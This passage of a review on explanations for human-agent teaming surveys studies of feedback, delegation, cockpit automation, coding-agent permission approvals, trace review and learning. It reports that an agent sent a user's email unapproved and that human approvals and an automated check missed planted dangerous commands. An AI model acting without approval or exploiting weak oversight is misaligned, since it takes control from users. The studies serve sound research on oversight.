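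The researchers compared four ways of presenting the robot's guess. A screen either drew a box around the one object the robot had chosen or showed every candidate with a confidence score. A voice either named the object whenever the guess changed or read out the likely candidates with their scores. Participants put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling with each kind of feedback and with none.

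| Measure | Type | Feedback compared with none | Visual compared with spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time the robot's guess was right | Behaviour | Higher with all four kinds | No significant difference |
| Number of times the guess changed | Behaviour | Lower with all four kinds | No significant difference |
| Trust | Opinion | Higher only with the single box, and only in sorting | Visual rated higher |
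| Understanding of the robot's plan | Opinion | No test reported | Visual rated higher |

The robot used the same software throughout, so its guesses improved because people steered differently. Someone who saw that the robot had chosen the wrong object could move the joystick to make her goal clearer. In research on legible motion, the robot makes its goal clear to the person, whereas here the robot's feedback helped the person make her goal clear to the robot.

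The recorded behaviour gives designers no clear reason to avoid spoken feedback, even though participants' opinions of it were unfavourable. With only 25 participants, however, the study could have missed a modest difference. Preferences for detail depended on the task. For the shelves, 52% preferred to see every candidate with its score, but only 16% did for the more cluttered recycling task, where 48% preferred the single box. The extra detail did not significantly improve the robot's guesses in either task.

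Belsare and colleagues found good evidence that feedback helps a person and a robot pursue the same goal. They did not show that the pair got more done, because they did not report how long the tasks took or how often people completed them.

### Whether the team beats its best member

These experiments compare teams with and without explanations. Deciding whether to form a team also requires knowing whether it does better than the person or the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

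The review describes two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues that show how this happens. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to accept its advice. Across the studies in the review, people and AI working together beat either one alone when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

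Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how human-AI teams performed compared with people alone, or with whichever of the human or AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to give less attention to these two features and more to how people and AI divide the work.

That advice is reasonable for AI that recommends decisions, which is what most of the experiments tested. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each partner in advance. The review also had to leave out jobs that neither partner can do alone, such as moving the heavy blocks, so it provides little evidence about robots and people who work side by side. It also doesn't show that explanations never help, because experiments with and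 without them differed in other ways, and the effects of good and bad explanations may have cancelled out.

The same researchers later found a more favourable result for explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. This time, AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests.

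A larger improvement over people working alone also does not show that explanations helped anyone catch errors. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time. If she accepts the AI's answer in a random half of cases, she will be right 80% of the time. If persuasive explanations lead her to accept it in 80% of cases, still at random, she will be right 86% of the time. Her results improve, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad, and the AI alone would still be right more often.

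Dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons in the 2026 analysis. This fits the idea behind coactive design that partners should take on different parts of a job, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Agents that explain themselves to other agents

Model reconciliation should be easier in some ways between software agents. One agent can send another its model directly, and two copies of the same program plan equally well. Agents can also read long messages quickly, so the main reason to keep explanations short is the resources needed to send them.

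Because communicating has drawbacks, an agent may be justified in leaving a lot out. Robohub's *Enabling human robot rescue teams* describes a system, built by Shah and Unhelkar, in which an agent weighs the likely benefit of passing on each new piece of information against the drawbacks of doing so. They tested it in more than 300 simulated rescues without people. Agents that communicated extensively completed tasks at a rate only 2% to 10% higher than agents that communicated 60% less.

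What agents share matters as well as how much. In the game with heavy blocks, teams of only software agents did better when they shared both their goals and their knowledge of the rooms, though sharing goals helped more. But teams with a human member were less effective when they shared both than when they shared only goals. A robot that works with both people and machines may therefore need to send them different messages about the same plan.

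## Control: deciding how much autonomy an agent gets

Someone who hands a whole job to an agent, instead of sharing the work and correcting the agent along the way, has to decide how much to leave to it. Explanations can help that person decide whether to delegate the task, whether to step in while the agent works, and whether to accept the result.

These decisions call for different information. Before the owner of a household robot lets it clear out her fridge, she needs to know how it behaves in many situations, including some she has never seen. To stop it from throwing out good milk, she needs to know what it is about to do early enough to intervene. Afterwards, she needs evidence of what it did, such as a photograph of the label. An explanation of why it threw out the milk helps with this last decision but comes too late for her to intervene.

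### Showing the moments when a choice matters

Most of what a person sees while watching an agent work doesn't help her judge it. A self-driving car may spend an hour in traffic without doing anything that distinguishes a good driver from a bad one. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) developed a program that picks out short clips of the moments when the agent's choice of action matters most.

The program uses action values. An action value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will earn if it takes a given action now and then carries on as usual. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often have such estimates. The importance of a state is:

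importance = highest action value − lowest action value

Suppose a robot vacuum on an open carpet assigns a value of 10 to turning left and 9.5 to turning right. The importance is the difference, 0.5, so the choice hardly matters. At the top of the stairs, it assigns 10 to reversing and −50 to driving on. The importance is now 60, so the stairs are far more likely to appear in the summary.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through 50 simulations and keeps clips of the five most important moments, replacing the least important clip when it finds a more important moment. Each clip lasts 40 steps and includes what happened just before and after the moment, because a single frame would mean little to a viewer.

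In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two of three agents playing a Pac-Man game and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better player. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. The odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS summaries as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading about the weakest and strongest agents. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest agent took more risks early in the game, which discouraged people from choosing it.

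A second version of the program avoids filling the summary with similar clips, such as five of nearly the same escape from a ghost. It compares each new moment with the most similar clip it already has and keeps the more important of the two. In a test with 48 new participants, this version made it easier to tell apart the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they chose. In the first experiment, people distinguished the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games better with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers cannot tell what a short summary has left out.

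The program could leave out serious faults because it judges importance by the agent's own values. A badly trained vacuum that has not learned to avoid stairs may value continuing forward almost as highly as reversing. The program would then rate the stairs as unimportant, and the owner might never see the fault that should stop her from using the machine. The experiments did not test decisions about whether to use an agent at all, since participants had to choose one of two agents.

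In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) summarized the states in which two agents would act differently. People who saw these summaries picked the better agent more successfully than people who saw summaries from HIGHLIGHTS, an older method. HIGHLIGHTS remains a standard comparison for new methods, including in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

### Critical states

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) used a similar idea but subtracted the average action value from the highest one. This change matters when an agent has many actions to choose from, like a car that can steer at any of a hundred angles. The values below are invented.

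| State with 100 possible actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|
| One action is disastrous (−50) and the others are fine (10) | 60 | 0.6 |
| One action is safe (10) and the others are disastrous (−50) | 60 | 59.4 |

Subtracting the worst value makes the two states look equally important, while subtracting the average ranks the second higher, since the agent has to get the action exactly right there. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when there are many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one.

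Huang and colleagues call a state critical if this difference exceeds a threshold. They propose showing people a policy's critical states before they use it. Suppose a self-driving car treats red lights and pedestrians on a crosswalk as critical, but not pedestrians who cross elsewhere. A passenger who notices this omission can refuse to ride, or ride and be ready to take over when someone steps into the road.

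However, people find it hard to notice when a critical state is missing. In the first of two studies, 72 people judged a program that plays the video game Pong. Some saw hand-picked sets of critical states, and most sets contained a deliberate error. Others read only that the program wins 95% of its games. People trusted the program much less if they saw it make a wrong move in a critical state, but leaving out a critical state did not significantly lower their trust. Almost half of those who had seen the program handle similar situations correctly still said they would take control at a critical moment, though they had no good reason to.

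The second study tested two programs that steered a simulated car on a highway. They crashed at similar rates, about once every 700 steps for the first and once every 640 for the second, but the second had trained for less time and failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both programs' behaviour in ten critical states, in random states or in a minute of continuous driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in particular situations.

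Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the weaker program (p = 0.001). They were also less likely to take over in general, so they did not simply become more suspicious. They reported more trust in the better program, but the difference was not significant. Participants answered questions about pictured situations, so the study does not show that a passenger in a moving car would remember the gap and react in time.

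### Agents that report their own competence

An agent could also tell people how good it is at the task they are about to give it. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes such a system for language models. The system sorts requests into 30 types and calculates how often each model wins on each type, using a large collection of votes in which people compared two models' answers. Users see the type assigned to their request and can correct it. The system then recommends the model with the best record on that type. If voters often declared a tie on that type, it adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a check by a second model.

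Knowing the type of request improved predictions of which answer people would prefer, but Gu did not test whether the reports help people delegate better. A high win rate also means only that people preferred a model's answers to other models' answers, so a model that wins most votes on travel questions may still book the wrong flight.

The scout robot's confidence reports helped people decide when to follow it. But each report covered a single building, so the experiment does not show whether a general report of the robot's competence would help people decide whether to use it at all.

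### Delegating some actions and not others

People may trust an agent to prepare something but not to carry it out. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students had all used chatbots but had little experience with agents. The tasks used files and an email account made up for the study. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

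| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out even though a mistake with the graded assignment could have done more harm. OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student, and nobody could take it back. With the assignment, the agent only identified the right file, which the student could check before submitting it. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone do not explain when people want to approve an action. They suggest it matters more whether the action can be undone and whether others will see it, but the tasks differed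 in too many ways to separate these two factors.

The term "delegation regret" describes a user's discomfort when an agent competently does something she would not have authorized. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. In the scheduling task, eight were surprised that it had saved a file to their folder.

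The email also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may have caused some of the discomfort. But the students' comments were mostly about the missing preview, and 15 of the 20 asked for better previews. A preview explains what the agent is about to do, which would have been more useful to the students than learning its reasons after the email was sent.

### Taking over and handing back tasks in a cockpit

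A pilot cannot preview every action of the software that helps her fly. Adaptive automation is meant to take over tasks when a person has too much to do and return them when she has too little. Its designers have to decide how much to show her and whether the software needs her consent.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested both choices at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Twenty-four Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation: responding to warning lights, retuning a radio on instruction, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks. The automation could do any of these tasks, but only about as well as a novice.

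The software estimated each pilot's workload from the tasks under way. With forced handoffs, it took over or returned a task automatically, and the pilot could not overrule it. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the pilot decided whether to make it. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for handoffs, while the opaque one showed only the switches. Every pilot spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations of handoff and display.

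Vogl and colleagues found that transparency raised workload (p = 0.002) and had no reliable effect on trust (p = 0.098), although they had predicted that it would reduce workload, improve situation awareness and raise trust. Voluntary handoffs improved trust (p = 0.002) and helped pilots keep track of what was happening. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs for demanding flights, and explanations mainly for training or on request.

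The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger than the case for opaque displays. When the simulation paused for questions about the situation, pilots scored 0.82 to 0.85 out of 1 with voluntary handoffs and 0.57 to 0.70 with forced ones. The evidence on trust is mostly that pilots with voluntary handoffs spent less time watching the fuel task while the software ran it, which the researchers interpret as trust. Another possible reason is that pilots automated the fuel task less often when handoffs were voluntary. Questionnaire answers about trust did not differ significantly between voluntary and forced handoffs.

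The finding on workload is harder to accept because the published averages seem to contradict it. The display significantly affected only two individual measures of workload, multitasking efficiency and the response to warning lights. The researchers reversed the sign of both scores so that a higher number meant more workload. With the original sign restored, multitasking efficiency averaged 0.62 and 0.64 with the opaque displays and 0.76 and 0.83 with the transparent ones. Responses to the lights were also slightly better with the transparent displays. These figures suggest that transparency made the work easier.

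The scores for predicting what would happen next have the same problem. According to the text, pilots did better with opaque displays, but the averages are higher for transparent displays (0.72 and 0.54) than for opaque ones (0.21 and 0.36). Either the table or the analysis may have the direction wrong. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence that designers should hide information from pilots. These scores don't affect its finding that consent matters more to trust than information does.

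### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Users of coding agents decide many times a day how much autonomy to give them. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before each action. Users can also let it work and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

As people gain experience with an agent, they more often let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. These trends are compatible because someone who no longer approves each step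 has to catch mistakes while the agent is running.

Anthropic attributes the shift to gradually growing trust, but notes that some users may just be changing a default setting to suit them. People who dislike the tool tend to stop using it, so the experienced group may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The figures also do not show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

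Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. The high rate may not reflect carelessness, since most requests are for safe, routine commands. To test whether approvals catch mistakes, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

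Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding human approval of every command would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode as the default for most subscribers. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not harm anything they cared about, and they might have read more carefully on their own machines. But the decline over a session is what you would expect if people get tired of reading requests. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation does not keep people safe, but points out that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

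Users read plans more critically than individual commands, perhaps because plans appear less often and describe the work in terms users care about. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This rate does not show that people are good at finding dangerous plans, since a user may reject a plan only because they want something done differently.

### Checking the result of a finished task

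Many people would rather leave an agent alone and check its work later, but then they have to judge the result from its execution trace. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this with Magentic-UI, an interface that displays a web-browsing agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

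In the first, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year would save with annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

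The second study compared three shorter ways to present a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A written answer linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as the price it used when several were available. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can make that mistake easier, because a sensible series of steps may include one the agent carried out badly.

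The researchers then built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and links to the relevant part of the trace. In the third study, people judged four answers with this interface and four with an interface based on the original. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Original | New | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
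|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two means in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. The first two effects could be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals include zero. The interval for the third effect, the rise in misplaced confidence, runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so it is barely distinguishable from zero.

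The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new one because they wrongly rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the original. If the time saving is real, the new interface helped people find errors sooner, but they still missed 11 and felt surer of those answers than with the original.

The ticks may have contributed to this, because the researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, it got a green tick. A checklist that compared the agent's claims with what its tools had returned, as Vineis and colleagues do, might expose more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also note that participants could use the browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several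 participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

### Feeling in control and having control

A person controls an agent if her decisions change what it does when it would otherwise go wrong, and she feels in control if she believes her decisions would do so. The testers who approved dangerous commands had the power to stop every one of them, but most did not use it. A company could truthfully report that a human had approved each command, even though the approvals prevented very little harm.

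The feeling matters in its own right because it affects whether people use an agent at all. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites earlier evidence that people become willing to work with an imperfect algorithm when they can modify its results. In the paper's own experiment, a language-model agent helped 248 people with six simulated everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers varied how much people took part in each stage to test what such involvement achieves.

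Being involved gave people some control because they could repair imperfect plans and correct errors as the agent worked, which improved the results. But in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Taking part was also mentally demanding and left people less confident in their decisions, whereas users of the new Magentic-UI interface became more confident without catching more errors. People's confidence is therefore an unreliable measure of how much control they have.

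Involvement also did not help people judge when to trust the outcome. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the same problem with finished tasks, where people accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable.

Developers can measure control more directly by planting errors and counting how many of them people stop, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. They should also count how often people block or spoil good work, since a user who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Control also requires that people can act on what they notice. A pilot with forced handoffs could see on the transparent display why the software was about to take a task, but could do nothing about it.

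The results also suggest asking for approval less often. Testers became less careful as requests accumulated, and the students mainly wanted the agent to ask before it sent an email. Users might review each request more carefully if the agent asked only before irreversible actions and showed exactly what it was about to do, though none of these studies tested that design.

Users still need those later checks after approving a plan, because the plan doesn't show mistakes the agent will make while carrying it out. A user can see from the plan that the agent intends to book a morning flight when she wants an evening one, but not that it will later misread the date on the airline's website.

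## Education: agents that explain so that people learn

Explanations meant for education succeed only if people know or can do more once they stop using the agent. Unlike someone who checks an agent's plan to make sure the agent does a job well, a trainee wants to do the job well herself, often where no agent can help. Only four of the 62 papers that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed name education as a motive, but researchers were already working on such explanations in military simulators in the 1990s.

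### Questioning simulated pilots and soldiers

After a live exercise, soldiers hold an after-action review to work out what happened and why. Core, Lane and colleagues point out in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2006) that the people who played the enemy usually take part and describe the exercise from their side. Simulators could replay events and list casualties, but trainees could not question the simulated soldiers. If a simulated team member ignored an order, the trainee could not tell whether it had misunderstood or refused, and so did not know whether to speak more clearly or give a better order.

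Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, describes Debrief, a program that lets people question a simulated fighter pilot. In one example, the pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on the radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot shoots it down. Afterwards, the user picks "I started using my weapons" from a summary of the mission and asks for the reason. Debrief finds the answer in four steps:

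1. It recalls what the pilot believed at that moment.
2. It reruns the decision with those beliefs, disconnected from the flight simulator, to confirm that the pilot would use weapons again.
3. It removes one fact at a time and reruns the decision. If the pilot now does something else, that fact mattered.
4. It reports the facts that mattered, along with something the pilot might have done in slightly different circumstances, which here is flying closer to the enemy.

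In this case, the facts include that the pilot had chosen an approach path and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. The user can then ask why the pilot believed the rules allowed it. Debrief replies that the aircraft was hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically and that the surveillance plane had confirmed this.

Karvonen and colleagues used similar logic when they edited prompts to find out what had misled a language model. The method suits teaching because a trainee also learns which circumstances call for a different action. However, Debrief may miss a reason when that reason is the absence of something, unless the programmer has recorded the absence explicitly.

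US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and building confidence in it. But these pilots already knew how to fly, and Johnson did not test whether Debrief makes anyone a better pilot.

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes a similar feature in Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game. The player commands about 120 soldiers in urban combat. During the review, she can click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about his platoon. If she asks about its mission, she might learn that the platoon is clearing a building by first securing the perimeter and then assaulting.

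The game stores the steps without the reasons for them, so it cannot explain to her why the perimeter comes first. That reason is probably what she most needs to learn, since it would also help her with buildings and missions outside the game.

Van Lent and colleagues removed questions about smaller units from the menu, partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Those answers could have been accurate and still taught trainees bad tactics. An agent used for training has to behave in a way worth copying as well as explain its behaviour accurately.

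Core and colleagues worked on the missing reasons in a follow-on project. In their example, a team throws a grenade into a room before entering it. A program that stores this as a fixed sequence cannot explain why the team throws the grenade, so they recommend that simulations represent the goals, preconditions and effects of each action. They also built a version for a negotiation exercise, in which the student plays an Army captain who must persuade a doctor to move his clinic out of danger. If the talks fail, the student can ask the doctor why and learn that the captain lost his trust. The simulated doctor's trust depends on how well he feels he knows the captain, whether he believes him and whether he thinks they share goals, so the student has something specific to practise.

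None of this shows that the explanations helped people learn. In an Army evaluation of Full Spectrum Command, 60% of soldiers said the game had high training value and 18% said it had little or none, but these are opinions about the whole game.

### Whether people prefer goals or beliefs

Maaike Harbers, Karel van den Bosch and John-Jules Meyer built virtual firefighters as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, so that trainees could ask about the goals and beliefs behind each action. A firefighter who carries a hose to a house might explain that he wants to put out the fire (a goal) or that he has seen smoke (a belief). To keep the explanations short, the researchers asked people which goals and beliefs they found most useful.

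Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, bring together three such studies. The averages below give each action equal weight.

| Participants | Task to explain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 navy instructors | Fighting a fire on a ship | Chose a goal about 75% of the time |
| 20 people new to firefighting | Fighting a house fire | Chose a belief about 64% of the time |
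| 30 people who knew the task | Making pancakes | Rated the nearest goal 3.0 out of 5, the nearest belief 2.6 and the next goal or action 2.3 |

Harbers and colleagues suggest that beginners need beliefs because beliefs are harder to guess from the situation, while experts think more about the overall purpose. Experience may explain less of the difference than the table implies, because the beginners also judged two kinds of action that the instructors did not. Beginners chose a belief for 85% of actions the agent had selected from several options and 97% of actions it took only under certain conditions. For the kinds of action that both groups judged, beginners chose a belief about 43% of the time and instructors about 25%.

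Both groups of experts preferred short explanations. When the navy instructors wrote their own, 62 of the 88 explanations contained a single goal or belief and the other 26 contained two. Harbers and colleagues recommend giving the goal and the belief directly above the action in the agent's goal tree. They make an exception when that goal adds almost no information, as in "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop". The agent should then give the next goal up, such as buying ingredients.

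The pancake study supports combining the two. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues report that the nearest goal was slightly better on average, but every action seemed to need at least one more element. Even the nearest goal scored only around the midpoint of the scale, so people did not find any single-element explanation especially useful.

Age may also affect which explanations people prefer. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017), 19 children with type 1 diabetes and 19 parents at a diabetes camp watched a small humanoid robot describe nine things it had done for an imaginary child called Jimmy. In one case, it told him to take dextrose when his blood sugar was too low. The belief-based explanation was that Jimmy did not yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and the goal-based one was that the robot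 wanted to teach him how to cope. Both groups preferred goal-based explanations overall, the median adult in seven of the nine cases and the median child in six. The difference between adults and children was small but statistically significant.

Neither explanation mentions that dextrose is a sugar and therefore raises blood sugar quickly, which is what Jimmy needs to understand. The robot's reason for giving advice differs from the reason the advice works, just as the platoon's list of steps does not explain why soldiers secure the perimeter first. People can prefer one explanation of an agent's reasons to another without learning much about the subject from either.

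A longer study tested whether explanations motivate children to keep learning. In *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) reports that children with diabetes aged 6 to 14 used a support system with a robot and an on-screen avatar for two and a half to three months. The system alternated between explanations based on reasons, explanations based on emotions and no explanations. Children followed its suggestions, such as playing a quiz or watching a video about diabetes, more often when it gave no explanation. Explanations had no detectable effect on the other measures, such as how often children went on with a quiz or asked for another tip. Even a good explanation may reduce learning if it makes a child less likely to do the exercise.

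### Coaching people to do a task better

A person may do a task badly because she misunderstands what counts as doing it well, which in reinforcement learning is the reward. In *An Explainable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Enabling Robots to Coach Humans*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019) use a robot that is already good at a task to coach a person. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* describes how the robot detects that the person's model of the task differs from its own and infers where.

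Suppose a trainee has to deliver a crate, and her score is 20 minus the number of minutes she takes. She does not know that the crate contains glass or that breaking it loses another 10 points. The figures are invented.

| Route | Minutes | Score the trainee expects | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Bumpy | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The trainee sets off on the bumpy route. This would be the best choice if breakages did not matter, so the robot infers that she probably does not know about the penalty. It could tell her to take the smooth route, which would correct this delivery. If it tells her instead that the crate contains glass and that breaking it loses 10 points, she can also make a good choice the next time she carries plates.

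The inference can be wrong, since she may know about the glass but not have noticed the smooth route. It is also hard to tell from what she does right after the coaching whether it has worked, because she may just be obeying. A better test would be to give her a different delivery without the robot's help.

Software can also turn an expert program's strategy into advice that people can remember. In the experiments for *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, people managed a virtual kitchen. An algorithm compared their actions with the best policy and picked the one short tip that would most reduce the gap in performance. The tips significantly improved people's results. A rule that people can remember is more useful for learning than a recommendation for each move, because they can apply it without the software.

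Das (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, asked whether a chess program can help weaker players improve by giving reasons for its moves. In a multi-day study, automatically generated reasons significantly improved people's play.

Even world-class chess players may be able to learn from a program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to strategic ideas, and kept the ideas that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same ideas.

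All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first. The final positions were new, so the players could not have memorised the solutions. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from differences between the positions. The grandmasters also learned from examples without any explanation in words. They could work out the idea behind a move themselves, which a beginner might not be able to do.

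### Testing people after the help is gone

The clearest way to measure learning is to take the agent away and compare people who had its help with people who did not. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments that did this, in which people made nutrition decisions with simulated AI advice.

In the first experiment, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before they decided. In the second, they made an initial choice before seeing the recommendation and explanation. The advice improved their decisions in both experiments, but they did not learn from it. In the third, people saw an explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. They made better decisions and also learned.

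Two more recent experiments tested people after they had used language models. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Some had an ordinary chatbot, some had a version that, instead of answers, gave hints designed with teachers, and some had only their usual materials. All the students then took an exam without AI.

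| Help during practice | Practice results compared with no AI | Exam results compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The hints prevented most of the harm, but students who received them were no better prepared for the exam than those who had practised without AI. A school that looked only at the practice results would have thought both chatbots were helping students learn.

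Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant about the underlying concepts tended to do better than those who had it write the code. This fits the nutrition experiments, but the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

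### Why an easier task may teach less

A likely reason for these results is that a recommendation lets people skip the thinking that would teach them something. Suppose a shopper wants the meal with more fibre. If an app recommends the second meal and explains that beans are high in fibre, she can follow the advice without reading the explanation. If it gives only the explanation, she has to look for the beans and connect them to her decision. She may then remember to look for them next time.

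Extra effort helps only if it goes into what the person is trying to learn. An app that described the beans in obscure technical language would also make the shopper work harder, but mostly at reading. An explanation without an answer can also fail if she knows too little to use it. A beginner may need to see some complete solutions before she can learn from hints.

These findings suggest that an explanation can help people check an agent's advice but teach them little. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighted routes helped people reject wrong exits, but someone who only checks whether a line crosses a wall gets little practice at solving mazes. The researchers did not test people on mazes without the highlighting, so it is unknown whether the highlighting led them to learn less.

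If an agent is reliable and always available, it may not matter that people learn less from it, but it matters more if they have to catch its mistakes. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right that skill at a task helps people judge an AI's advice, a trainee doctor who follows explained recommendations for years without learning from them may never become good at noticing when one is wrong.

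## Debugging: finding faults through explanations

Someone debugging an agent knows that it did something wrong and needs to find the cause precisely enough to change the right line of code, instruction or piece of hardware. Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, points out that programmers usually detect a defect because the program behaves unexpectedly, and that they have to explain that behaviour to locate the cause. In the agent programs he considers, behaviour comes from beliefs and goals, which give the agent its reasons, and from rules, which largely determine how it acts on those reasons.

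### Asking a program why

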